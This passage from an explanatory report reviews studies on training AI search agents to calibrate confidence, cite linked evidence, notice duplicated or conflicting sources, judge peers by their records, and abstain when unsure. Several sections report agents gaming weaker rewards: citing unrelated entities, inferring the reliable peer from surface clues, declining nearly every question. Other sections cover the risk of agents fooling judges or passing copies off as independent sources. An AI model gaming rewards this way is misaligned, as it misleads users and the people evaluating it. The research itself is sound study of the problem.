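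A developer can also lower a model's confidence without retraining it. Xuan and colleagues softened all the scores by a fixed amount, which cut the smallest model's gap only from 61 to 58 points. They did not fit the amount to the data, as a developer normally would, so the comparison favors training. But training also changed which answers got the higher confidence, which no rescaling can do. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the smallest model gave the right one higher confidence 76% of the time after training with the margin-separated reward, up from 70%. The two larger models improved by similar amounts.

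The improvement partly carried over to live web search, where Xuan and colleagues report better calibration, with accuracy within one point of the original agents'. The smallest model gave the right answer higher confidence in 82% of pairs, up from 66%, but the Qwen3 model did so in 77%, down from 83%. When they used the same reward to train an agent that runs code, its gap fell from 15 to 6 points on MATH-500, but only from 69 to 57 on the 2024 AIME problems.

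Training compared these models' answers with known ones, so the models could not earn reward by persuading an AI judge. They learned to report doubt, but the reward gave them no credit for searching again to resolve it. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about frontier agents.

### Rewards for a chain of cited evidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to train away the shortcuts they had found with a method called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards. It uses artificial questions that chain several facts together. For example, a question might ask who runs the company that bought the firm founded by the inventor of a certain battery. A language model splits it into single statements with blanks: person A invented the battery, A founded firm B, company C bought B, and D runs C. An AI judge then scores the agent's response in three steps:

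1. It checks whether the response names whoever or whatever belongs in each blank.
2. It fills in the blanks and checks whether the cited pages support each statement.
3. Starting from the final answer, it follows the names that statements share, and discards any statement that doesn't connect to the answer.

The score is the share of statements that remain after all three steps. The reward is 0 if the final answer is wrong. If it is right, the reward is 0.7 plus up to 0.3, depending on how the score compares with the best score among the attempts at that question.

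The table gives results with the longest text budget. The accuracy figures are averages over four sets of hard search questions, and the evidence figures cover part of one set.

| Measure | Before this training | Right answers only | Right answers and citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, 4-billion-parameter model | 30.3% | 28.7% | 36.6% |
| Accuracy, 30-billion-parameter model | 37.6% | 37.0% | 43.0% |
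| Pages cited, larger model | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements supported, of 10.1, larger model | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Statements also linked to the answer, larger model | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

The large accuracy gains suggest that the agents learned to check more clues before answering. The number of tool calls kept rising during this training, but fell when only right answers were rewarded. The gains in evidence are more modest, and about half of the statements still lacked a complete chain of support after training. The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so an agent can get full marks even if it cites the right pages for the wrong sentences.

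The agents did game a weaker version of the reward. Without the third step, they learned to name people and companies that fitted a single statement but were unrelated to the answer, and average accuracy fell from 36.6% to 31.9%. When wrong answers could also earn credit for their evidence, accuracy fell to 27.1%, below where it had started. Zhang and colleagues also counted at most 20 cited addresses, to stop agents from citing large numbers of pages.

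People agreed with 95.1% of the judge's verdicts on whether pages supported a statement. But they checked only ten responses, all written before the reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the agents later learned to fool the judge. An outside test of research reports, which used a different judge, provides better evidence. On that test, the larger model scored 42.0 after training with citations and 39.3 after training on right answers alone. OpenAI's research agent, which is not recent, scored 46.5.

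The larger model gained 6.0 points over training on right answers alone, compared with 8.0 for the smaller model. With a shorter text budget, the gains were 2.6 and 5.1 points, respectively. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect a frontier agent to gain as much.

A simpler reward can teach an agent to find the right source. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked one citation in each of 350 passages from computer science papers and rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for finding the cited paper. Its accuracy on 299 newer passages rose from 49.4% to 59.8%. Gemma 4 31B, which is about eight times the size and did not have this training, scored 72.0%. Software checked whether the papers matched, so again the model could not earn rewards by pleasing a judge, but the reward doesn't test whether the cited paper supports the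 passage.

### Rewards for noticing copies and conflicts

An answer's citations can all be correct and still trace back to a single source or leave out a page that disagrees. Zhao and colleagues found false corroboration in a third of the answers they audited, then turned their audit into a training reward. A judge tests each answer in six layers and labels it with the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The examples below use the invented revenue figure.

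| Layer | What the answer must do | An answer that fails there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cite an existing page on the subject | Gives $4.2 billion with no link |
| 2 | Cite at least two supporting pages | Gives one link |
| 3 | Cite pages with at least two evidence roots | Links to two reprints of one agency story |
| 4 | Acknowledge any conflict among the pages found | Ignores a page that gives $3.9 billion |
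| 5 | Attribute each position to its source or, if the sources agree, summarise them without overstating | Mentions only that "figures differ" |
| 6 | Weigh conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | Prefers an old blog post to the accounts |

For a revenue figure, the second layer sets the wrong goal. An answer that cites only the firm's 2025 accounts gets a 2, although the accounts settle the question. Training on these labels rewards an agent for adding a second link, but not for preferring the primary source to two independent news stories.

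Ordinary answers rarely reach the later layers, so Zhao and colleagues built examples by rewriting answers and inserting pages that agreed or conflicted with the real ones. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and lack of web clutter found 90.5% of the inserted pages without a false alarm. A model trained on such data could have learned to spot inserted pages instead of conflicts. After the team matched each inserted page to the style of its neighbours, the rule found none.

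They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge. It gave exactly the right label to 83.9% of 1,160 test answers, up from 38.3% before training. The best untrained model, GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 86.6% with 80 times as many parameters. The trained judge is probably less accurate on ordinary answers, because the test answers were built the same way as the training data and experts had removed cases whose verdicts they disputed.

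Finally, Qwen3-8B was trained to write answers using the small judge's labels as the only reward. The question and search results were fixed, so the model could not look for a better source, and it was not rewarded for factual accuracy. On 512 questions, the mean label assigned by Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Gemini's labels were not part of the reward, but Gemini had screened constructed examples, so the two judges may share some preferences.

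Much of the rise comes from the first layer. This table, calculated from the published labels, shows the share of answers reaching each layer that failed it.

| Layer | Failed before training | Failed after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Citation exists | 36% | 4% |
| 2. Two supporting pages | 13% | 1% |
| 3. Independent roots | 43% | 35% |
| 4. Conflict acknowledged | 39% | 35% |
| 5. Sources attributed or summarised properly | 54% | 60% |

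The model learned to cite sources, and to cite more than one page. It improved somewhat at choosing independent sources and hardly at all at noticing conflicts. Different and possibly harder questions reached the later layers after training, so progress there may be greater than the table shows. Even so, if the answers that gained a valid citation had scored only as well as those that already had one, the mean label would have risen to about 3.8. That rise is roughly two thirds of the actual improvement.

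Zhao and colleagues propose a good test for gaming. If all the supporting pages for a question share one root, no honest answer can get a label above 3. Any higher label must come from a judge's error or from an agent that has learned to pass copies off as independent. They report no result for this test.

Frontier agents would probably gain less because they seldom omit citations. The commercial answers in the team's audit already averaged 4.48, more than Qwen3-8B reached after training, although they had passed a correctness check and answered different questions.

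### Learning whom to trust from a record

Zhou and colleagues found in experiments that small models mostly ignored their peers' track records, and designed Epistemic Context Learning to change that. In the first stage, the model sees only the earlier rounds and has to name the most reliable peer. In the second, it gets a new question with the peers' answers and its own verdict on the peers, but not the earlier rounds. Training rewards the model for naming the right peer in the first stage and for answering correctly in the second.

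When peers shared only their answers, this training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 73.0% to 81.1% on mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% on programming, compared with ordinary training on the same information. The separation was essential, because accuracy fell to 62.2% and 55.4% when the model was rewarded for naming the reliable peer but saw everything at once. It had learned to pick the peer from clues in the current answers, which earned the reward without using the record.

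A harder test used four peers. One was always right and three gave plausible wrong answers, except in the last column of the table, where the previously reliable peer was wrong and a previously unreliable one was right. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions when peers shared only their answers. The two Qwen models were the only ones with special training, and the others only followed the two-stage instructions.

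| Model | No record | With record | Roles reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

This is direct evidence that the habit extends beyond small models, even without training. The gains of 3 to 5 points for DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini amount to only three or four questions, but Gemini's gain is too large to dismiss.

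The last column shows that the models used the record, because every model did worse when the record misled it than with no record at all. By these figures, using the record improves results unless the roles are reversed on more than about 38% to 65% of questions, depending on the model. Occasional errors by a good service are therefore tolerable, but an unannounced model update that makes the service worse on every question is much more dangerous.

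A bigger obstacle for answer services is that the record contained the peers' past answers but not the correct answers, so the model had to work out for itself who had been right. Frontier models named the reliable peer at least 85% of the time even on graduate-level science questions, while the trained Qwen models managed only 40% to 53% (guessing would give 25%). An agent that asks a service for facts it doesn't know can't judge the service's record this way. It would have to build the record from answers it has checked.

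### Declining to answer and searching only when needed

The simplest way to train a model to admit ignorance is to give it a fixed reward for declining to answer. If declining earns 0.4, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 40%. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 7-billion-parameter search agent. When training started from scratch, a reward of just 0.05 made the agent decline 99.9% of questions.

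The way GRPO compares attempts probably explains this collapse. If seven attempts at a question are wrong and earn 0, and one declines and earns 0.05, GRPO reinforces declining as strongly as if it had earned 1. Early in training, when nearly every attempt fails, the model therefore learns mainly to decline.

Their own method sets the reward for declining separately for each question. An earlier version of the agent attempts the question to estimate the success rate *p*. In the best-performing variant of the method, declining then earns 1 − *p*^0.2, which is about 0.45 at a success rate of 5% and 0.13 at 50%. Answering earns more on average than declining once the chance of success exceeds about 25%. The method also lowers the reward for declining whenever the agent declines more often than expected. Before this training, the agent learned to search by imitating 5,000 examples from a stronger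 model.

| Training after the imitation stage | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No payment for declining | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 55.9% |
| Fixed payment of 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 64.9% |
| Payment set for each question | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 66.2% |

With the per-question reward for declining, the agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only about two right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. An AI model judged whether answers were right, but the agent earned the reward for declining directly, so it had little room to gain reward by exploiting the judge. The study tested only one 7-billion-parameter model. Mixing unanswerable questions into the training data did not replace the reward, since after the imitation stage the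 agent still declined less than 2% of questions even when 30% of those in training had no answer.

Other training aims to reduce unnecessary requests for help. *SAAS* (2026) penalises every search on questions that the model can answer alone. On questions that need searches, it penalises only those beyond a minimum. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct. This should save money, but it could also discourage checking, because a search that confirms a right answer can be penalised. In the comparison by Xuan and colleagues, an earlier method that penalises excessive searching made calibration worse in four of nine cases.

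### Training compared with prompts, fixed checks and tools

Nobody seems to have trained an agent specifically to judge written answers from a commercial AI service, with their links and missing context. Epistemic Context Learning comes closest to such training, but its peers mostly answer multiple-choice questions. The closest test is by Yang and colleagues, who had a subagent return false summaries. They also had a subagent answer questions about long documents, and its false claim reached the final answer 94.7% of the time. The false claim replaced the right answer in 91.9% of cases even on questions that the models got right without the subagent.

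Yang and colleagues found that further training did little to reduce the adoption of false results without harming accuracy. Instructions to verify results gave the best overall balance across search, subagents and code, although models still adopted most of the false search results. Models that reason at length before answering also did better. The reasoning version of the larger Qwen3 model adopted 57.7% of false search results, compared with 75.7% for the ordinary version, but the gap was much smaller for false subagent results (35.5% compared with 38.6%).

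A good prompt can sometimes match training. With the two-stage instructions from Epistemic Context Learning but no training, Qwen3-4B did better than its trained version on two of four tests where peers shared only their answers, and worse on the other two. But training improved Qwen3-8B's scores by 11 to 18 points on all four tests. Developers should probably try the instructions first, particularly with a frontier model, which they often can't train.

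Training is unlikely to work better than a tool for errors that software can detect. The link checker described earlier cut dead links to below 1% for three models without training. None of the citation rewards above has been shown to reach a rate that low. Deleting duplicate pages is also easier than training a model to ignore repetition.

Fixed checks can also protect an agent from a bad tool. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), AI models investigated cyberattacks using four detectors, and their accuracy fell sharply when one detector gave corrupted results. A program that tested the detectors' claims against evidence the detectors could not influence recovered most of the lost accuracy at a fraction of the models' cost. When that evidence was noisy, its errors carried over into the program's results. An agent that checks an answer service against a company's accounts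 faces the same risk, so its builder has to measure how often the accounts, or the program that reads them, are wrong.
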